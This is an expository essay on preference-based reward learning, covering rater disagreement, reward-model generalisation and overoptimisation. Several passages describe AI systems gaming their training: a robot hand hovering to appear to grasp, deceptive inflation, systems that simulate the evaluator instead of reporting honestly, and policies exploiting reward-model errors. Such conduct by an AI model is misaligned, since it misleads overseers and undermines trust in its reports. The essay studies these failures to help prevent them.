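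If evaluators judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by total reward, the learner treats their judgements of decisions as rewards for events. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this mistake. At the junction, a has a regret of 0 and d a regret of 0.4, so the learner could fit the comparisons with rewards of 0 for a, 0 at B and −0.4 for d. A robot trained on these rewards would correctly take a, but like a robot with the shaped reward, it could fail if the environment changed so that a led to a dead end.

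The two models agree when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the episode and contain only actions with predictable results. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there, so the choice of model matters more for short clips of robots than for single answers from a chatbot.

### When raters disagree

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons from many people as though one person had made them all. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer X by 1 point and 40 percent prefer answer Y by 10 points. Averaged over everyone, Y is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 points. But if all the raters choose the answer they like more, X wins 60 percent of the comparisons and gets the higher score, by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The data would be the same whether the minority preferred Y by 1 point or by 1,000.

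Raters' occasional mistakes can partly reveal how strong their preferences are, because raters err more often when their preference is slight. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer X by 1 point and 40 percent prefer Y by 10 points. If they err as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the first group chooses X only 73 percent of the time, and the second group almost never does. X then wins 44 percent of comparisons, so Y scores higher. But if the majority preferred X by 3 points instead of 1, X would win 57 percent of comparisons, although Y would still be better by 2.2 points on average.

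*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the learner's data, such as the identity of the rater. The paper proves that fitting a single score to data with hidden context implicitly ranks the options by their Borda count, an option's average chance of beating the alternatives. Borda count is a voting rule, so developers who pool comparisons are using one, perhaps without realising it.

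This rule can reverse a majority's choice when the data include a third option. Suppose the 60 percent rank the answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the 40 percent rank them Y, Z, X. All the raters are consistent and compare every pair equally often:

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% against Y, 60% against Z | 60% |
| Y | 40% against X, 100% against Z | 70% |
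| Z | 40% against X, 0% against Y | 20% |

Y now scores higher than X, and the fitted model predicts that Y beats X about 58 percent of the time, although raters chose X in 60 percent of those comparisons. Unlike the circular preferences discussed earlier, these majorities have a clear order, with X first. Adding Z changed the result because the minority could then show how low they rank X. Whether a minority's strong preference should outweigh a majority's mild one is an ethical question, but here the answer depends on which other options a developer happened to include.

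Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. Developers can use a wide range to spot disagreement that a single score would hide.

Another approach is to learn each person's reward from a few of their choices. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, that predicts a new rater's next choice from some of their earlier comparisons. They prove that it can remain wrong about some raters even with unlimited comparisons, because it multiplies the average of a rater's choices by fixed numbers, while that average levels off as preferences get stronger. In a case with one feature, preference strengths of 1 and 4 give averages of 0.46 and 0.96, so a multiplier that is correct for the weaker preference would estimate the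 stronger one at about 2.1 instead of 4.

They suggest also recording how long each choice takes, since response time can indicate how strong a preference is. They report that this improves predictions of both simulated and real decisions. Their proof covers only a single-layer network of a restricted form, so it does not show that comparisons contain too little information to learn the strength of preferences. If one rater follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, a method without those restrictions could learn the strengths from enough varied comparisons.

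### When raters cannot see everything

Even a single, consistent rater can mislead the learner if the rater can't see all the facts. The simulated robot hand that hovered between the camera and the object exploited this kind of error. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the researchers corrected it by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

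Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) develop a general theory of such failures in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the evaluator sees only part of what happened, forms beliefs about the rest, and compares clips by the return those beliefs lead them to expect. If the learner ignores the hidden part, it trains the policy to maximise how good its behaviour looks. They define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with some reference policy:

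- Deceptive inflation: the policy looks better than the reference, and the evaluator overestimates it by more on average.
- Overjustification: the policy is actually worse than the reference, but the evaluator underestimates it by less on average.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. In the hand example, suppose a real grasp is worth 1, and an evaluator who sees fingers over the object thinks a grasp is 80 percent likely. Suppose also that the hand can remove all doubt by turning the object towards the camera, but the time this wastes subtracts 0.1.

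| Behaviour | True value | Apparent value | Overestimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps every time | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Grasps and shows the object | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Grasps 7 times in 10, otherwise visibly drops it | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Hovers in front of the object | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Hovering is deceptive inflation compared with the clumsy grasp. A hand that has not yet learned to grasp reliably would get more reward by hovering than by practising. Showing the object is overjustification compared with the reliable grasp, because the hand gives up some real value to make a better impression.

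Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly the best, it must show at least one of these faults compared with the truly best policy. The proof follows from a simple identity:

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

The policy that looks best has an apparent value at least as high as that of the truly best policy, but its true value is lower. Its value must therefore be overestimated more, or underestimated less, than that of the truly best policy.

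A learner could do better if it knew what the evaluator saw and believed. Lang and colleagues show that the feedback then sometimes determines the return up to a constant, but in other realistic cases leaves some ambiguity. In the hand example, even a learner with a correct model of the evaluator could not distinguish grasping from hovering if the two always looked identical to the evaluator.

### Asking the system what it knows

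If the robot's own sensors register whether it is holding the object, one could train it to answer questions about what the evaluator can't see. But people would also have to supply the training labels for those answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu named this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), where "latent" means hidden from the people asking.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that learns to say whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels every training example correctly, so the system would give the same answers in training whether it learned to report if the code is correct or to report what the engineer would believe. The answers would differ later, on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where an honest answer would be most useful.

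Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, which is giving the correct answer, from honesty, which is giving the answer that the system itself considers most probable. A sufficiently capable system with enough information is truthful whenever it is honest, so rewarding correct answers can encourage honesty during training. But the same reward also encourages simulating the evaluator. They prove two results about this second possibility:

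1. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will simulate the evaluator, because doing so earns more reward than honesty.
2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce a simulator of the evaluator.

The second result, the impossibility theorem, assumes that the reward depends only on the evaluator's best guess and that the training method does not distinguish between systems that perform optimally in training. To simplify the problem, the proof also assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that the system makes no errors about what it directly observes, and that each question is about the value of one variable. Without these simplifications, honesty would probably be harder to achieve, since a system might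 have no concept that matches the question.

The theorem shows that such training cannot guarantee honesty, but it gives no probability of failure. A training method would avoid this problem if it favoured honest systems over simulators that perform equally well. One way might be to inspect the system's internal workings and reward it for reporting what it represents as true. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback of this kind but offer no solution. Ordinary training might also favour honesty through its inductive bias, though the theorem gives no reason to expect this. The theorem would not apply if the evaluator were reliable in every situation the system could encounter, but people would then have less need for the system's answers.

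### Learning people's biases from data

A developer could try to learn a behavioural model instead of assuming one. Hong and colleagues describe several attempts. Shah and colleagues (2019) used demonstrations on many similar tasks and found it difficult to learn biases without prior knowledge of them. Reddy and colleagues (2018) learned only people's mistaken beliefs about how their actions affect the world, and this made the inferred rewards more accurate.

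Chan and colleagues found that a learner that knows the type of bias can sometimes infer more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one. As with noisy comparisons, predictable errors can reveal how strong a preference is.

Researchers can measure a known type of bias by watching people in a task with known rewards. Suppose a person who knows the true rewards at the junction faces it 100 times and takes *a* 60 times. The logarithm of the odds is 0.4, which gives a discount factor of 0.9 if *b* = 1. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the person's true rate of taking *a* runs from about 50 to 69 percent, so the discount factor could be anywhere from 0.5 to more than 1. Estimating it to within 0.01 would take about 160,000 choices. A better-designed task would need fewer, but the person might still discount points in a game differently from money or health.

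Learning a human's biases is therefore most promising where the designer can identify the bias, measure it in the setting where it matters, and restrict the reward to a few unknown numbers. Hong and colleagues' bound suggests that a better estimate of the bias would then give a more accurate estimate of the reward. If the reward is unrestricted, Skalse and Abate's theorems still apply, and even knowing the discount factor to within 0.01 would guarantee very little about the accuracy of the learned reward.

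## How reward models judge cases unlike their training data

Even with reliable evaluators and the right behavioural model, people judge only a small fraction of the cases that a reward model will later score. Its scores for the rest depend on how the network generalises from those judgments.

In a reward model for text, the new final layer added to the language model computes

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

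Here h is the list of numbers with which the network represents the prompt x and the answer y just before the final layer, and w is a list of weights. Suppose one number in h is high for polite answers and another for answers that contain computer code, but the evaluators never saw any code. Training then adjusts the weight for politeness and leaves the weight for code near its starting value, because changing it wouldn't improve the prediction of any recorded choice. That arbitrary weight still affects the score of every later answer with code in it. (In practice, training usually adjusts h as well as w.)

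The score of a new case therefore depends on which of the language model's existing representations happened to predict the evaluators' choices, and on how much the case differs from the training data. Suppose training gets the weight for length slightly wrong, by 0.1 for every 100 words. This error changes the score gap between two answers by a negligible 0.1 if they differ by 100 words, but by 2 if they differ by 2,000 words, which is enough to turn an even choice into a predicted preference of 88 percent for one answer.

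Zhao uses the term "reward-model generalisation gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on the answers evaluators compared and its accuracy on the optimised policy's answers. A reward model can also have high overall accuracy on held-back comparisons but fail systematically on some kinds of prompt or for a minority of raters. The robot reward models trained on few examples of failure had a similar weakness.

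### Love and freedom

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured how much the starting model affects a reward model's scores. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the reward models on the same comparisons, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

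To check whether this pattern was general, the researchers took ten leading open reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, from the leaderboard of *RewardBench* (2024), a public test of reward models. They wrote 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They also used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into agency words, such as "success" and "skills", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships.

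On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, both differences reversed. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.40 to 0.43, which Christian and colleagues call a medium effect. The group averages were thus about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the rankings followed bell curves, a random ranking from the higher group would exceed a random one from the lower group about 61 percent of the time.

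The highest-scoring words matter most, since training pushes a policy towards them. On average, the Gemma-based models' top ten contained five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models' top ten contained 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The Llama-based models therefore also favoured communion in their top ten, but less strongly. A second dictionary of moral terms gave less consistent results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, both when asked for the best thing and when asked for the worst, which is hard to interpret as a value.

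The same difference appears in the language models themselves. Llama gives agency words relatively higher probabilities on the positive prompts, and Gemma does the same for communion words, both before and after the companies trained them to follow instructions. To compare two language models over their whole shared vocabulary, the researchers used a relative of DPO's implicit reward:

score = ½(p + q) × ln(q/p)

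where p is a word's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The logarithm alone would give too much importance to words that neither model would ever output. A word that goes from a trillionth to a billionth has a logarithm of 6.9, and one that goes from 10 to 50 percent has only 1.6. After multiplying by the average probability, the first scores almost zero and the second 0.48. Between the smaller models, "Freedom" had the highest score of about 85,500 entries and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that the researchers tried, and the gap generally grew with model size.

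The ten public reward models also differed in their training data and methods, so the researchers trained their own, starting from small versions of Llama and Gemma and keeping everything else identical. With about 77,000 comparisons from one dataset, the gap was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over about the first third of training, then stayed roughly constant. With a second dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap, but overcoming most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

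That number does not apply to every starting model. Reward models trained from Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than those from Gemma, and 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between them and either of the others. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That group used a method designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its biases.

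The experiment shows that a developer can change such rankings by choosing a different starting model, while keeping the human judgements the same. It doesn't show which ranking is right, since people also disagree about love and freedom. The 54 prompts are close to two questions, each worded 27 ways, and one-word answers are a narrow test, although the earlier study found similar patterns in longer answers.

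### Shortcut features

A shortcut feature predicts evaluators' choices in the training data but isn't what they care about. Common examples are length, elaborate formatting and agreement with the user. A reward model can learn to reward a shortcut because doing so is consistent with the data.

Suppose evaluators care only about whether an answer is correct. In every recorded comparison, one answer is correct and long and the other is wrong and short, and evaluators choose the correct one 88 percent of the time. A score gap of 2 predicts this rate exactly, and a reward model can divide the 2 points between correctness and length in any way. The table shows how often each version predicts that the correct answer will win:

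| Points for being correct, for being long | Correct and long against wrong and short | Correct and short against wrong and long |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 and 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0.2 and 1.8 | 88% | 17% |
| 0 and 2 | 88% | 12% |

All four fit the data perfectly, and held-back comparisons from the same source would not distinguish them. In Pukdee and colleagues' terms, the connectivity between these data and the new case is zero.

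The starting representations affect which version training produces. Training usually starts with small weights and changes each one in proportion to how much its feature differs between the two answers. If the network represents both features equally strongly, it ends up with the second version. If instead correctness changes one number in h by 1 and length changes another by 3, the weight for length grows three times as fast and multiplies a number three times as large, so length receives nine times as many points. This gives the third version, which usually predicts that a long wrong answer will beat a short correct one.

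Comparisons between short correct answers and long wrong ones would show which version fits. If evaluators also chose the correct answers 88 percent of the time in these comparisons, only the first version would fit.

In real data, shortcuts are less reliable and can change direction between datasets. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, counted how often the preferred answer was the longer one. It was longer 59 percent of the time in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, but only 43, 38 and 34 percent of the time in three harmlessness datasets. Always choosing the longer answer would therefore do better than chance on the first dataset and worse than chance on the other three.

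An answer's length is sometimes relevant to judging it. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models explicit measurements of an answer's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal. The models' scores for predicting human choices in an Anthropic dataset rose from below 0.74 to as high as 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This improvement is within one dataset, so it doesn't show whether these features would predict choices as well elsewhere.

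### Accurate rewards that taught robots to fail

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, demonstrated the problem on three simulated robot tasks. A program that knew the true reward supplied the comparisons, more than 52,000 of them, so a shortage of data could not explain the results. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

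| Task | Accuracy on held-back comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the robot should bring a spoon to a person's mouth. Nearly all the recorded attempts approached from the front, where moving the spoon further back also brings it closer to the mouth. The learned reward favoured positions further back instead of positions closer to the mouth. With the spoon 10 centimetres in front of the mouth, at the mouth, and 10 centimetres behind it, a reward for closeness would be −10, 0 and −10, whereas a reward for being further back would be −10, 0 and 10. The two rewards agree in front of the mouth, where nearly all the data were, but the second is highest when the spoon is behind the person's head.

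In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher score than the successful one, so the fault lay in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The reward model's input included the speeds of the joints, which did not affect the true reward, and removing such irrelevant inputs greatly improved the policy. The researchers could identify those inputs because they had written the true reward, but a developer learning a reward from people has to guess which inputs to remove.

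### Penalising known shortcuts

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, propose a method called PRISM that discourages several shortcuts at once. It measures each answer's length and variety of vocabulary directly, and has GPT-4o rate qualities such as sycophancy, meaning how much the answer flatters the user or agrees with them. It then changes the Bradley–Terry loss to

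loss = −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − λ₁K) + λ₂R

K is close to 1 if the two answers have similar shortcut features and close to 0 if they differ. Subtracting it trains the reward model to leave a wider score gap between answers of similar length and tone, which it can do only by using other features. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each shortcut feature across a batch of answers. A correlation of 0.5 with length adds 0.25 to R, which adds 0.025 to the loss at λ₂ = 0.1, the largest value used.

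PRISM scored 87.8 percent on *RewardBench*, compared with 87.0 for the best rival method and 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, all starting from a Llama model of the same size. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models respond to content instead of style, it scored 71.0, compared with 70.1 for the next best model. Its rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, while an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length.

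Despite its overall gain on RM-Bench, PRISM did poorly at the benchmark's hard level, where the better answer is the plainer one. It was right only 46.9 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, compared with 90.6 percent at the easy level, where the better answer is the more elaborate one. Nine of the twelve other reward models in the comparison also scored below 50 percent at the hard level, and the best reached 53.0 percent. One possible explanation is that RM-Bench varies formatting, such as headings and bullet points, which is not on the list of shortcuts that PRISM measures and penalises.

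Penalising correlation also loses useful information if the feature matters, as length does when a question needs a long answer. The qualities that GPT-4o rated included helpfulness and creativity, which evaluators may want. Ye and colleagues keep the penalties small, but a developer still has to decide which features are shortcuts and can't do so from the comparisons alone.

### From one dataset to another

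Le and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one. Researchers use it as a stand-in for a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. Le and colleagues tested the reward models on the usual held-back comparisons and also on comparisons from other sources.

They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each one, they trained a small reward model, the teacher, on half of the original comparisons. The teacher then labelled the other half with probabilities, and a larger model, the student, learned only from those labels. The researchers tested the student on held-back comparisons from the same dataset and, without further training, on the other two datasets of the same kind. They did this with both Llama and Qwen models and averaged three runs. The table shows the accuracy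 of Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset:

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Large student, ordinary training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Large student, with ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Large model, original HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

With ordinary training, the student did slightly better than its teacher on HelpSteer3 but barely better than guessing on Anthropic's comparisons. A large model trained on Anthropic's labels reached 72.6 percent on those comparisons.

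Le and colleagues suggest that training on one dataset moves the student's internal representations towards features specific to that dataset, and away from more general ones that the language model already had. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and penalises the student for moving away from it:

loss = preference loss + λ × average of (h_student − h_original)²

The average covers every number in the last layer's representations of the two answers. On an unfamiliar dataset, students with ordinary training were on average 6.4 percentage points less accurate than a large model trained on that dataset's original labels. ANCHOR reduced this gap to 5.5 points. Most of the gap remained even without weak labels, since large models trained on a different dataset's original labels were still 5.2 points behind. Weak labels added 1.15 points to the gap with ordinary training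 and 0.23 with ANCHOR.

Further tests partly support the proposed cause. Representations moved less with ANCHOR, and a simple classifier that used them as input predicted human preferences better, by 4.9 points on Anthropic's comparisons. But the strongest penalty, which kept the representations closest to the original, gave worse accuracy, so some movement is useful. ANCHOR also failed to help in some cases. For example, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8 percent on Anthropic's comparisons with ANCHOR and 59.4 percent without it.

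The researchers do not claim that shifts in the representations are the only cause, since the datasets differ in several ways. HelpSteer3's preferred answers are about seven times as long as Anthropic's, and its prompts are more than three times as long. The standards of judgement also differ. People made the comparisons in both of those datasets, while GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be disagreements between judges, which no reward model could predict from one dataset alone.

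Preserving the original representations may also preserve the biases that Christian and colleagues found in them. They found a large gap between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma, using a different training method that also preserves features of the starting model. Nobody has yet reported whether ANCHOR preserves these biases. If it does, developers would have to choose between better transfer to new kinds of answers and freedom from the starting model's preferences.

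### Matching new objects to familiar ones

A robot's learned reward can be unreliable for objects that weren't in its training data. Suppose a person shows a robot how to pack for an art class by putting a paintbrush in a bag. The learned reward may cover only paintbrushes, so its score for packing modelling clay could be almost anything. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) leaves the learned reward unchanged and uses a language model to translate each new scene into a familiar one.

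The language model, GPT-4o, receives measurements from the person's demonstrations and from other behaviour in the same scenes, such as the robot taking the shortest path. It compares the two and writes down what the person seems to want but never states, for example "pack art supplies". When the robot later encounters a new object, GPT-4o classifies it as relevant or irrelevant to that aim. The system treats a relevant object as the training object with the same role, so clay counts as a paintbrush, and treats an irrelevant one as a distraction. The existing reward function then scores the scene with these substitutions.

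Matching objects by appearance can fail because a dish scrubber looks more like a paintbrush than clay does, and matching them by words can confuse a paintbrush with a toothbrush. The researchers compared the methods on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, measuring how often each method correctly predicted which of two robot movements the simulated person preferred. GIFT beat the next best method by 20 percent on packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by 7 percent on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. A version without the inferred aim often rejected relevant objects. GIFT also worked on a real robot arm, which packed the clay and stored a phone among the valuables.

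The demonstrations still don't determine the aim. If someone packs a metal paintbrush, they might want art supplies or metal objects, and the language model's inductive bias now determines which aim the system infers, instead of the reward network's. A person can read the inferred aim and notice a mistake, which is much harder with a list of weights. Amin and colleagues warn that the language model may describe the aim too broadly or too narrowly, and that their system does not yet detect when its inference is uncertain. They also assumed in their experiments that the robot had a description of each object, but in practice these descriptions could be wrong.

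### What the benchmarks test

Most benchmarks measure how often a reward model gives the highest score to the best answer to a prompt. *RewardBench* uses pairs of answers about chat, reasoning and safety, and by 2025 many reward models were scoring above 80 percent on it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with new prompts from people, and scores on it are about 20 points lower on average. Its 1,865 cases cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, following exact instructions, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most cases, the reward model must pick the best of four answers instead of two.

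*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small language model acting as a judge, scored 80.4 percent on the old test and 55.8 percent on the new one, leaving out the questions with several good answers. Part of that drop comes from the format, since a random guess is right half the time with two answers but only a quarter of the time with four. Measured as a share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, the results are 61 and 41 percent. Scores on individual subjects also varied widely around the average. The model scored 74.8 percent on staying on topic but 26.7 percent on exact instructions, barely better than guessing.

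Training on more comparisons has raised reward models' scores. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models trained on 26 million pairs selected by people and language models together. In July 2025, its 8-billion-parameter model ranked first among open reward models on seven benchmarks, and its 1.7-billion-parameter model had a higher average score than the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model. The gain extended across several kinds of question, since the benchmarks covered general preferences, correctness, safety and resistance to being swayed by style.

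Other benchmarks avoid relying on anyone's taste by using tasks with checkable answers. One of them, PPE Correctness, has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, drawn from tests of mathematics, science, programming and following instructions, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). Such tests can show that a reward model recognises a correct proof, but not how it ranks love and freedom. The ten models that Christian and colleagues studied all ranked in the top 40 on *RewardBench*, but that ranking did not reveal the difference between them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also argues that benchmarks mostly apply general standards of quality and overlook preferences that depend on the user.

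A high benchmark score is also weak evidence of how a reward model judges unfamiliar cases if its training data contained cases similar to the benchmark's. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the developers of one leading reward model had to remove 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with *RewardBench* prompts. Even without overlap, a benchmark's answers are fixed in advance, so they cannot include those that a policy would discover by training against the reward model being tested.

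## What happens when a learned reward is optimised

An optimiser generates many answers and keeps the ones with the highest scores. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so choosing by score favours overrated answers, even if the reward model underrates answers just as often. Auctions have the same problem, since the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

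The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the true values of the possible answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors are independent of them and follow the same curve. The score is the sum of the two, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 answers scores about 3.5. Its true value is only about 1.8, as a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shows:

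expected true value = score × Var(value) / [Var(value) + Var(error)]

The true values and the errors have equal variance here, so each contributes half of the winning score. With a perfect reward model, the winning answer would be worth 2.5. If the errors had three times the variance of the true values, the winning answer would score 5.0 but be worth only about 1.3.

A wider search makes the overestimate larger. The best of 10,000 answers scores about 5.4 but is worth 2.7, so the gap has grown from 1.8 to 2.7. The true value has also risen, and with errors of this kind it always will, so optimising harder does no harm even though the results fall short of the score. Overoptimisation, where the true value falls, requires a different kind of error.

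### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed errors in a learned reward can cancel all the benefit of optimising it. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of losses from natural disasters, the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. Bell curves have light tails, so extreme values are very rare. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

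To see the difference, keep the bell curve for true values but suppose that the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, for any x above 1. The table gives the average true value of the answers whose scores exceed a threshold:

| Score above | Bell-curve errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

If the errors follow a bell curve, an answer that scores 10 most likely has a true value of about 5 and an error of about 5. If the errors are heavy-tailed, one answer in 1,000 has an error above 10, but a true value of 10 practically never occurs. Almost every answer that scores above 10 is therefore an ordinary answer with a huge error. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the answers above it falls back to 0, the average for all answers.

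A KL penalty need not prevent this. With these errors, the starting model gives an answer with an error above 1,000 once in a billion times. Suppose training raises that to once in a hundred and changes nothing else. The average score rises by about 15, although 99 answers in 100 are no different from before. The KL divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000000001) + 0.99 × ln 0.99 ≈ 0.15

which is less than the 0.37 for moving from a 50–50 split to 90–10 in the earlier example. A policy could get the same 15 points more cheaply by producing errors above a million once in 100,000 answers, for a divergence of about 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach any average score at a divergence as close to zero as one likes. With bell-curve errors, by contrast, producing an error of 1,000 once in a hundred answers would cost a divergence of about 5,000.

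Training will not necessarily find such a policy, because many other policies also score highly and the one that training reaches depends on the algorithm. A developer can also rule out the problem by capping the reward. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings, and the larger one to score 16,000 chatbot answers. The scores mostly followed a bell curve, although the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for strings that the larger model would overrate. Using the best one they found in 1 percent of answers would raise a policy's average reward by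 less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but the researchers measured only the tails of the scores because they couldn't observe the errors. They also doubt that real errors are independent of true value, so the reassuring theorem may not apply.

### A large model in place of people

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true value of many answers, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

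The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers fitted a curve to the gold score for each of two methods of optimisation, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − c × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − c × ln d)

The coefficient a sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and c sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it later. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it can be calculated from n alone. With invented coefficients of a = 1 and c = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers, and falls back to zero at d = 5. Halving c would double both the peak score and the value of d at which it occurs.

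Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from searches of up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The other curve cannot be right for very small d, because its slope there is infinite.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n, measured by KL divergence, to reach the same gold score. Best-of-n only selects from what the starting model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step, and some of those changes affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised.

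Larger proxies had a smaller c, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons had no effect on it.

Policy size made little difference to over-optimisation, though the researchers tested only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, did find an effect of size when they trained models on questions about images, using hand-written scoring rules instead of learned rewards.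 When the rule checked only the form of an answer, a judge model classed 43 percent of a 2-billion-parameter model's answers as exploiting the rule, compared with 18 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model. Even so, the judge rated 55 percent of the larger model's answers worse than those the model gave before this training.

Gao and colleagues think the two coefficients reflect different kinds of error. Independent noise, as in the best-of-100 example, lowers the coefficient *a* but can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to shortcut features, such as length, that stop predicting quality outside the training data.

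A larger reward model is not reliably harder to exploit than a smaller one when the two also differ in other ways. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit reward models. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 68 to 84 percent of pairs, but each did poorly on at least one type of exploit. When the exploit was to remove an answer's hedges, one 3-billion-parameter model scored the good answer higher only 21 percent of the time. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most types of exploit.

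### Limits of a simulated standard

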